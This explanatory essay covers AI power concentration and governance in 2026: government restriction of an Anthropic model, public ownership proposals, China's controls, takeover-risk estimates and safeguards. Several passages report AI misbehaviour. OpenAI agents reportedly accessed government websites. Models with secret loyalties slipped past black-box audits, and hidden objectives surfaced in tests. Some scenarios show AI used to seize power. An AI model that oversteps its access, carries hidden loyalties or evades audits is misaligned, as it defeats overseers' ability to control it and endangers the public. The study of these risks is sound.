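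A dispute over Claude Fable 5 soon tested the arrangement. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected users. Anthropic had judged Fable 5 ready for release, but the government ordered a temporary restriction on access because it believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to AI developers, had reportedly alerted the government. The Cairo Review reports that officials offered no public evidence and that Anthropic considered the problem limited.

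The episode showed that the US government could hold back a product without owning the developer or having a settled legal procedure. Intelligence agencies, the White House and the companies seem to have improvised the decision. The episode also gave cloud providers an important role in deciding what reaches the public, since they host the models and can see some signs of misuse. Amazon invests in Anthropic and develops its own models, so officials who rely on Amazon's warnings depend on a company with interests of its own.

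The Cairo Review expects the confusion to produce demands for clearer government powers. It also warns that foreign customers may turn to Chinese open-weight models, which Washington cannot withdraw. Tighter control over American developers could therefore spread AI more widely by strengthening their competitors.

### Would shares give the public control?

On June 5 Trump told reporters that the government might take shares in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and called this "a beautiful thing". People who agreed on little else supported the idea. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had privately suggested a government stake to officials and, in April, proposed a public wealth fund. On June 2 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would require the largest AI companies to give half their stock to a public fund. The fund would pay dividends, and Lichtenberg reports that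 it would also give Americans voting rights and seats on company boards.

OpenAI has proposed a much smaller share of 5%. At Anthropic's first-day valuation, a 5% stake would be worth about $88 billion, but it would not give the public fund enough votes to stop a merger, dismiss a chief executive or delay a model. With a 50% stake, the fund could normally do all three. Even then, founders with special voting shares, such as Anthropic's, might be able to outvote the fund unless the law changed their rights.

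The rights attached to a government's shares can matter more than the size of its stake. When the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it received no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. In 2021 a Chinese state-backed fund bought only 1% of an important subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. A small stake that carries special powers is called a golden share. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the Trump administration holds shares, warrants or golden shares in roughly 20 private companies.

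If AI companies made large profits, public shares would spread them more widely, but OpenAI's internal documents projected $44 billion in losses between 2023 and 2029. A government that owned part of a developer would also gain financially from lax regulation. The public could receive a dividend without having any influence over how the company used its best model.

### The September commitment and the October task force

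On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. It recommended internal safety controls and left audits to each company's board (Görgen 2026, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*). No public authority would receive the companies' reports or punish anyone who broke the commitment. The signing came days after OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the financial markets regulator earlier that year.

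The companies therefore kept making most of the decisions, and the president publicly approved their self-regulation. Basu (2026) argues in *Trump, Big AI go all-in together* that neither Trump nor the industry's leaders could plausibly deny responsibility if things went wrong. Shared responsibility gives the president a political reason to watch the companies and to defend them when they make mistakes.

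Trump then announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", on October 4. The Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as its leader. At its first meeting, the task force ordered a report on the risks AI poses to cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of the models. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the task force also told Emil Michael to set up an incident reporting system.

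Michael is the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the memorandum justifying its designation. A reporting system might give the government the information that the September commitment had left with the companies. It would also give that information to Michael, whose department buys AI and has punished a developer for refusing its terms. The task force had ordered a study and a reporting system but had not taken over any decision about what developers could build, so the United States was still mainly gathering information.

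### How China steers its developers

China's leading developers are mostly private companies too. Beijing would face few legal obstacles to taking them over, but the Cairo Review argues that it rarely needs to, because it has many other ways to direct them. Companies must register AI services with regulators before offering them to the Chinese public. Officials can also open a data-security review, give informal instructions, or send state contracts to companies that cooperate. These tools come close to soft nationalization, but they grew out of the Communist Party's long-standing supervision of business.

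The Chinese state also has influence over AI developers through their access to chips. Developers have too few, and state-owned enterprises are building computing centres whose capacity the government can direct towards favoured projects. China's latest five-year plan includes tests of AI models, a national system for monitoring computing capacity and government purchases of computing services. A developer could remain private but be unable to get enough chips to train a leading model unless it pursued the state's goals.

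China's government has shown how quickly it can discipline a powerful company. In November 2020, regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares to the public two days before trading was due to begin. The sale would have raised over $34 billion, a record at the time. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had recently criticized financial regulators in a speech. He disappeared from public view for months and later gave up control of the company. Unlike Anthropic, Ant did not challenge the government in court.

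Using this authority could hold back Chinese developers, who need ambitious engineers, foreign customers and the freedom to try ideas that officials might not understand. If Beijing took over a laboratory, the best researchers might leave and the work might slow down, even with more chips. The Cairo Review therefore warns that China could gradually stifle its developers with supervision, while the United States could leave its companies alone until a crisis and then intervene in a hurry.

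AI companies' relationship with the armed forces is also less one-sided than outsiders often suppose. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI developers are deeply involved in China's military industry, whereas Anthropic has placed engineers inside the US National Security Agency to help with cyber operations against China. Chinese military projects are secret, so the lack of public evidence proves little. China's army can also run open-weight models without asking the companies that made them.

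Those models also weaken Beijing's control, because it cannot decide who runs them abroad. Beijing could still forbid the release of new ones, and would have more reason to if models became decisive weapons, a company resisted its instructions, or war over Taiwan seemed close. Even then, according to the Cairo Review, it would probably begin with stricter licences, more party officials inside the companies and guaranteed government access to their models.

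Many Chinese analysts regard the punishment of Anthropic and the company's work for the National Security Agency as proof that American developers serve the state. Americans interpret events in China in much the same way. If each government believes that the other already controls its laboratories, each has a reason to take more control of its own.

### One estimate of who would end up in charge

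*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, November 26, 2026), an essay for Forethought, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. This estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes led by the head of an AI company account for about 8 of the 23 percentage points, or about a third of the total.

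The figures are the judgements of one author, nonplus, who combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were also gut estimates, and who gives wide ranges around the results. The 23% assumes that superintelligence arrives and that developers make it reliably obedient. If it had an 80% chance of arriving this century, and developers had a 50% chance of succeeding, the figure would contribute about 9 percentage points to the overall risk. Obedience also matters because several routes would be harder if most powerful systems refused unlawful orders.

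The figure for company leaders is low mainly because their own governments could stop them. nonplus argues that a state can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. In 2026 the US government restricted a model and threatened a company's business within days, which supports the second claim. The first has less support, because developers still control most of the information about their unreleased models. If secrecy or rapid progress made the company routes twice as likely and left the others unchanged, the company routes would rise to 16% and the total to about 31%.

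The limit of 25 people excludes many worrying outcomes. A ruling party with thousands of influential members or a wealthy class of shareholders could dominate the world without meeting the definition. The remaining 77% therefore includes futures in which most people have very little power.

The estimate also suggests that firms and governments could own the technology together. A president may lack the AI that a chief executive could supply in return for an army and legal authority, and neither would then have much reason to stop the other. Resistance would have to come from courts, legislatures and rival companies.

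### Who should own it?

Supporters of public ownership argue that a technology capable of replacing most workers should be accountable to more people than its investors. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders favour "public AI", which public institutions would build and run for everyone's benefit. In a small example from Switzerland, two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released an open model called Apertus in September 2025. A public model gives people an alternative if private companies raise prices or deny them access, but it can't restrain a company whose model is far better.

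Senator Sanders's bill would directly affect the leading companies, but its success would depend on who voted the public's shares. A president who controlled half the votes in every major developer could coordinate all of them, including those that would otherwise compete or object. If many independent trustees voted the shares, no politician could easily use the shares to take command. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that had already begun. His warning applies especially to a fund under presidential control, but also to informal partnerships between the White House and private owners.

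The case for a state-led project rests largely on security. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of what a project backed by the US government would require, the consultancy Gladstone AI found that leading developers and data centres were badly exposed to foreign spies and saboteurs. It described an attack costing about $20,000 that could disable a $2 billion data centre for at least six months. The state has counterintelligence agencies and legal powers that companies lack. But secrecy that keeps out foreign spies would also exclude journalists, most legislators and competing researchers. A single project would leave fewer independent people able to notice or resist an abuse of power.

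Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects state control. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), he argued that an authority strong enough to supervise all advanced computing would itself threaten freedom. He prefers competition, existing laws and rules aimed at particular harms. That approach would keep power divided as long as several developers had similar capabilities, as they have so far. It offers much less protection if one company pulls far ahead, because competitors could no longer restrain it and the state might lack both the information and the powers to step in.

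## What could keep the power divided?

In late 2026, competition between several developers with similar models does more than any law to keep power over AI divided. That competition would no longer limit power if one developer pulled far ahead, so researchers, executives and officials have proposed rules to share advanced AI more widely or restrict what its owners can do with it. Most of these rules need an enforcer, and an enforcer strong enough to restrain the leading developer could itself become dangerous.

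### Several developers or one project

If several developers have equally good AI, none can easily use it against the public or a rival, because the other side can get AI just as good. A customer can also change suppliers, as the Pentagon did when it fell out with Anthropic and turned to OpenAI. Competition protects mainly against domination by one company, and does less to restrain a president who can put pressure on every developer in the country. Forethought considers a coup much more likely if only one project builds frontier AI, but still sees a serious risk with several.

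Cotra thinks it would be difficult to deliberately keep several companies level, and warns that a tighter race leaves less time to make AI safe. A developer with a three-month lead can spend almost that long on extra safety work and still finish first, but one that is level with its rivals would fall behind as soon as it did the same. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a mathematical model of such a race, in which adding teams could increase the danger, and so could telling the teams more about one another's progress. The second result is a difficulty for proposals that developers publish more.

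Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recently delayed initial training of the company's next models from November 2026 to January 2027. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that he called the six-week delay "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. However, Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or perhaps slightly more, because Anthropic's other research continues. If so, Anthropic also gives up much less than six weeks of its lead.

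A single international project would remove the race. Its members would pool their chips and researchers and could spend as long as they needed on safety. The closest precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed that an international authority control all dangerous atomic work and punish violators, with no country able to veto the punishment. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the system was working.

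An AI project would similarly have to recruit or stop every state that could compete with it, which would leave no rival able to resist whoever ran it. Forethought advises governments to avoid centralizing AI development unless they need to in order to reduce other risks, and to design any central project so that a small group could not use it to stage a coup.

### Selling outsiders the models a company uses itself

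In June 2026, Cotra suggested two rules to apply if one company does pull ahead. The first would require the company to sell any model it uses internally to anyone who wants it. The company could then no longer automate its research in secret or develop weapons with AI that nobody else had. Other people would know what the best AI could do and could use it to defend themselves. An outsider would have to check which models the company's staff and research systems were using.

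A company could follow this rule and still keep most of the benefit. It might set a price that few could afford, or run a million copies itself and leave only enough chips for customers to run a thousand. So the rule would also have to cover prices and computing power.

Cotra's rule could also push companies to sell dangerous models. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its safeguards against misuse. Under the rule, it would have to stop using those models or sell them anyway. Stopping would slow the race, but a company under pressure from investors might prefer to sell. Selling only to approved buyers would be safer, but whoever approved the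 buyers would then decide who had access to power.

### AI that obeys the law

Cotra's second rule would require companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, and to have internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train them to do otherwise. This would make it harder for a company head or a president to use an obedient AI workforce to seize power. Forethought adds that AI systems doing AI research should refuse to help anyone get around security or insert hidden loyalties into models, and that several independent groups should test whether the models follow their rules. Anthropic already tells Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate power grabs, including by Anthropic itself, but Anthropic wrote that rule and could change it.

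The protection depends on who makes and interprets the law. In a dictatorship, a law-abiding robot army obeys the dictator. Laws in a democracy can be out of date, which is partly why Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for "all lawful uses". A model trained only to obey the law might have helped with any mass surveillance the law didn't forbid. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's article, thought governments were more likely to partly or fully nationalize AI companies, and that the executive branch would then control in detail what the models were trained to value.

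A leader might also remove the safeguards before seizing power. Forethought accepts this but replies that a leader acting alone could not remove some of them, such as oversight by another branch of government. Safeguards might also keep a tempting opportunity from arising.

### Audits for hidden loyalties

An AI model that appears obedient might secretly serve one person. Forethought recommends that auditors examine the model, its training data and the code used to train it. The audits would mainly protect against an executive who built a secret loyalty into models sold to the army. Governments would have to require the audits by law or as a condition of purchase, since such an executive would be unlikely to volunteer for them.

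*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes the first test models built to have limited secret loyalties. Audits that examined only the models' answers failed to detect these loyalties. Such audits easily miss a loyalty that rarely shows. If it affected one prompt in a million, an auditor who tried 100,000 random prompts would have only about a 10% chance of seeing it.

Deeper access to a model helps auditors find hidden objectives. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave four teams a model with a hidden objective. The three teams that could study its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which had access to neither, did not. A dishonest company could give auditors false training records, though, so auditors might need to watch the training as it happens.

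### Strong AI for courts, legislatures and opposition parties

If a president had excellent AI and no one else did, courts and opponents might not recognize a carefully planned takeover until it was too late. With their own AI, judges could test legal arguments written by the president's AI, and an opposition party could look for the purpose behind a series of small decrees. Forethought wants developers to share their AI's capabilities with several independent groups, and governments to build technical expertise in legislatures as well as in the executive. The legislature would probably have to guarantee and fund access to AI for courts and opponents, because few presidents would choose to equip them.

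A president's office could run far more copies of a model than a court could, so access to the same model would not give them equal power. If every institution used the same developer's model, a hidden loyalty in it could affect them all. Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers and let no one person direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

Splitting an army's robots among several suppliers makes it less likely that someone could control the whole army, but more likely that someone could control part of it. Suppose three suppliers each provide a third of the robots, and each has an independent 5% chance of being compromised. The chance that all three are compromised is one in 8,000, but the chance that at least one is compromised is 14%. Past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so one compromised third could be enough to seize power unless the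 other robots can and do stop it.

### Monitoring large chip clusters

Frontier AI needs thousands of advanced chips, which few companies can make. A government could therefore register chips when they leave the factory and inspect the places where they end up. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. Inspectors would read the snapshots on a sample of chips and compare them with the developer's records of its training runs.

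Inspectors could detect a forbidden training run by checking a small sample of chips. If a developer used 1% of its registered chips for the run, an inspector who checked 300 at random would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one of them. Such inspections could reveal a secret project at a company or in another country, and an international agreement to limit AI would need something like them. States would have to admit the inspectors and punish developers who hid chips.

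The system would fail if developers could get enough unregistered chips. It is most practical while TSMC makes nearly all the best chips using ASML's machines. Huawei already makes over a million AI chips a year. If China also builds its own advanced lithography machines, the inspectors will need its cooperation.

Better algorithms would also let smaller, less visible clusters produce powerful models. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. About 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at a third of full speed, could perform 10^26 operations in a year. Such a cluster would have less than 1% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

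American law controls chip exports, but no public system tracks what developers do with their chips in the United States. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei supports three chip bills: the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security acts. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require a way to confirm the location of exported chips. That could expose smuggling to China but not a secret project at an American company.

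### Amodei's plan for slower development

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that the United States regulate frontier AI in stages instead of stopping it. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would then examine the model, and evaluators inside each company would have almost the same access as employees. The government could block a model's training or internal use as well as its release.

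Parekh compares the evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, and says the power to block training comes close to requiring a licence to train. But access does not guarantee that anyone will act on what they find. Federal officials worked inside Lehman Brothers for months before it collapsed in 2008.

The most unusual part of the plan is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build its successors. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) interprets the shorter wait as a sign of commercial pressure. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. For the 14-day version, the estimated delays are about two weeks and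 four weeks, respectively. These are the middle values of wide ranges, and for the longer wait Lifland generously assumes that the law takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

A waiting period before developers could use new models for AI research could make a runaway lead less likely by slowing the growth of AI capabilities. If capability doubled every month, a developer three months ahead would have AI eight times as capable as its rival's. If the rule lengthened the doubling time to two months, the same lead would give it AI only 2.8 times as capable. If the rule also exempted models that only matched an existing one, then under a 90-day wait, a rival 90 days behind might be able to start using its equivalent model on the same day as the leader. But during the wait, the leader could still use its new model for other purposes, such as designing weapons or planning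 a coup.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. He argues that large developers can absorb the fixed costs but businesses making many small custom models cannot. A compliance cost of $50 million a year would be about 0.1% of the revenue Anthropic was earning in May, but it could bankrupt a start-up.

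A law that covered only the most capable models would spare most small companies, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that people can download and modify. How much the law protected large companies would therefore depend on which models it covered.

Amodei's motives are also disputed. Thompson (2026) argued in *Frontier Overhangs* that the leading labs might sincerely want to slow down but would also benefit strategically from doing so. Karpf (2026) questioned in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the company winning the race should decide how fast it goes. Both were responding to a September essay. Amodei's November plan would give the decision over pace to a public agency, but Anthropic could still influence how Congress wrote the rules.

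Lifland considers the plan too weak. He thinks that it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligence safe, and that the United States is not that far ahead of China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then seek an international agreement. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

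They also disagree about what to limit. Amodei prefers to block models that become too capable for their safeguards, while Lifland favours limits on the computing power used for AI research. Such a limit would be easier to check, because chips can be counted, and would stop the richest developer from buying faster research than its rivals.

### Antitrust law and bargaining over data

Antitrust law could stop a leading developer from buying its closest rivals or signing contracts that deny them scarce chips. In the United States, the government or an injured competitor can take such cases to court. But a company can legally become a monopoly by making a better product, so a developer that pulled ahead by automating its research might not break any law.

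Antitrust cases are also slow. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the judge did not decide on remedies until September 2025. Antitrust law could obstruct safety measures, because competitors who privately agree to delay their products risk being treated as a cartel.

In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue that governments should relax antitrust rules for people who produce information. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and most of the profit goes to companies that can afford to collect and process the information. They warn that the extreme case would be a "capital singularity", in which a few owners or even one hold nearly all financial and market power.

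Vincent and colleagues propose that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users combine their data and choose trusted organizations to negotiate for them. These organizations could demand payment, limit how developers used the data and require reports. Sellers who set terms together may break antitrust law, so Vincent and colleagues ask regulators to create explicit exemptions. They suggest that US states could also protect such groups.

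The proposal would spread AI's profits more widely, and a large enough coalition could withhold data from a developer it distrusted. But the coalition's bargaining power would last only as long as AI needed new information from people. Developers already have much of what people have published, and AI can learn some skills from problems whose answers a computer can check.

A prominent court case also gave writers limited leverage. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for downloading pirated copies of their books, but the judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use.

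### Restricted nanofactories and active shields

In 2003 Phoenix and Treder proposed a single international programme to develop nanofactories for molecular manufacturing and distribute them widely. Each factory would make only designs that a central administrator had approved, so people could make medicines or computers but not weapons. Fewer countries would have a reason to develop their own factories if useful ones were easily available. Phoenix and Treder intended the plan to prevent both a monopoly on production and a secret arms race.

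The administrator would have to protect every factory against tampering, because one unrestricted factory could soon multiply into a vast number. The administrator would also have enormous power, since it could refuse to let a country or a political opponent make food, medicine or computers.

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler relied more on defence. He proposed doing dangerous research in sealed laboratories and letting the public use assemblers that could make only certain things. He also imagined "active shields", automated systems that would find and destroy hostile machines much as the immune system destroys viruses. He hoped engineers could design shields that protected people but were useless for attack. To work, the shields would have to be almost everywhere before an attack began, and those living near them would have to trust whoever had built them.

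### An enforcer that could itself dominate

An authority that can inspect every data centre and stop any training run could block every developer except one, creating the monopoly it was supposed to prevent. Amodei wants clear procedures so that officials cannot make arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable because the science of assessing AI risks is so immature, but would still rather leave them to the government than to the companies. The Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic gives reason to fear that officials might use such a power to punish a critic.

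A weak authority, by contrast, can't enforce its rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites but can't punish anyone. It reports violations to the UN Security Council, where any of five countries can block action. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

Dividing the enforcer's powers could reduce the danger. One body could inspect developers, another could decide whether to block a model, and a court could hear appeals. None of them would build frontier AI. This system would be slower than a single enforcer, which could matter if AI were improving within weeks. It would also have to be in place before a company or government became strong enough to ignore it.

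Forethought argues that even powerful leaders have a reason to support strong safeguards now, because they do not know who will end up in control. That reason is strongest while several developers and countries are closely matched, and it weakens for any leader who becomes confident of winning.

### The danger of sharing too widely

Spreading powerful AI prevents domination but also gives it to more people who might misuse it. Suppose each person or group with a dangerous model has a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. With 10 independent users, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 0.1% a year, and with 10,000 it is about 63%. These figures are illustrative, and better defences would lower them, but they show why it matters whether a dozen institutions or everyone has access.

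Nobody can take back published model weights. This makes open-weight models dangerous if misused, but also the most dependable protection against a company or government that cuts off people's access to AI. Vincent and colleagues doubt that open models are enough to spread power, because closed models may stay better and people need capital to profit from open ones. The case for publishing weights is strongest for models whose misuse society can withstand. For more dangerous models, giving courts, legislatures and several competing companies access would divide power with less risk than publishing the weights.

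### What exists in December 2026

California and New York require frontier developers to publish a safety framework, summaries of their tests, and reports on their models' capabilities and risks, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. European Union law requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report incidents. These laws help outsiders notice a dangerous lead, but most measures that would directly limit one are voluntary or do not exist yet.

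| Measure | Already in law or use | Still only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside companies | Anthropic has begun working with them voluntarily | A legal duty for all frontier developers |
| Waiting before a new model helps build the next | 14 days at Anthropic | 60 to 90 days by law |
| Power to block training | No established US procedure | A federal agency with defined procedures |
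| Sale of every model used internally | No requirement | Cotra's first rule |
| AI that refuses to help seize power | Anthropic's own rules for Claude | A legal duty to train law-following AI, with outside checks |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Research experiments | Routine audits |
| AI for courts and opposition parties | Ordinary commercial access | Guaranteed access to the strongest models |
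| Chip monitoring | Export licences | Location checks and inspection of large clusters |
| Antitrust | Laws on mergers and monopolies | Exemptions for collective bargaining over data |
| Restricted nanofactories and active shields | None, since nobody has built a nanofactory | The whole system |

Congress had passed none of Amodei's proposals by early December. Parekh reports that Democrats will control both houses from January 2027 and that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill, which would need President Trump's signature. Amodei wants any federal law to set minimum standards and let states go further in most areas, so that a weak national law would not override stronger state ones.
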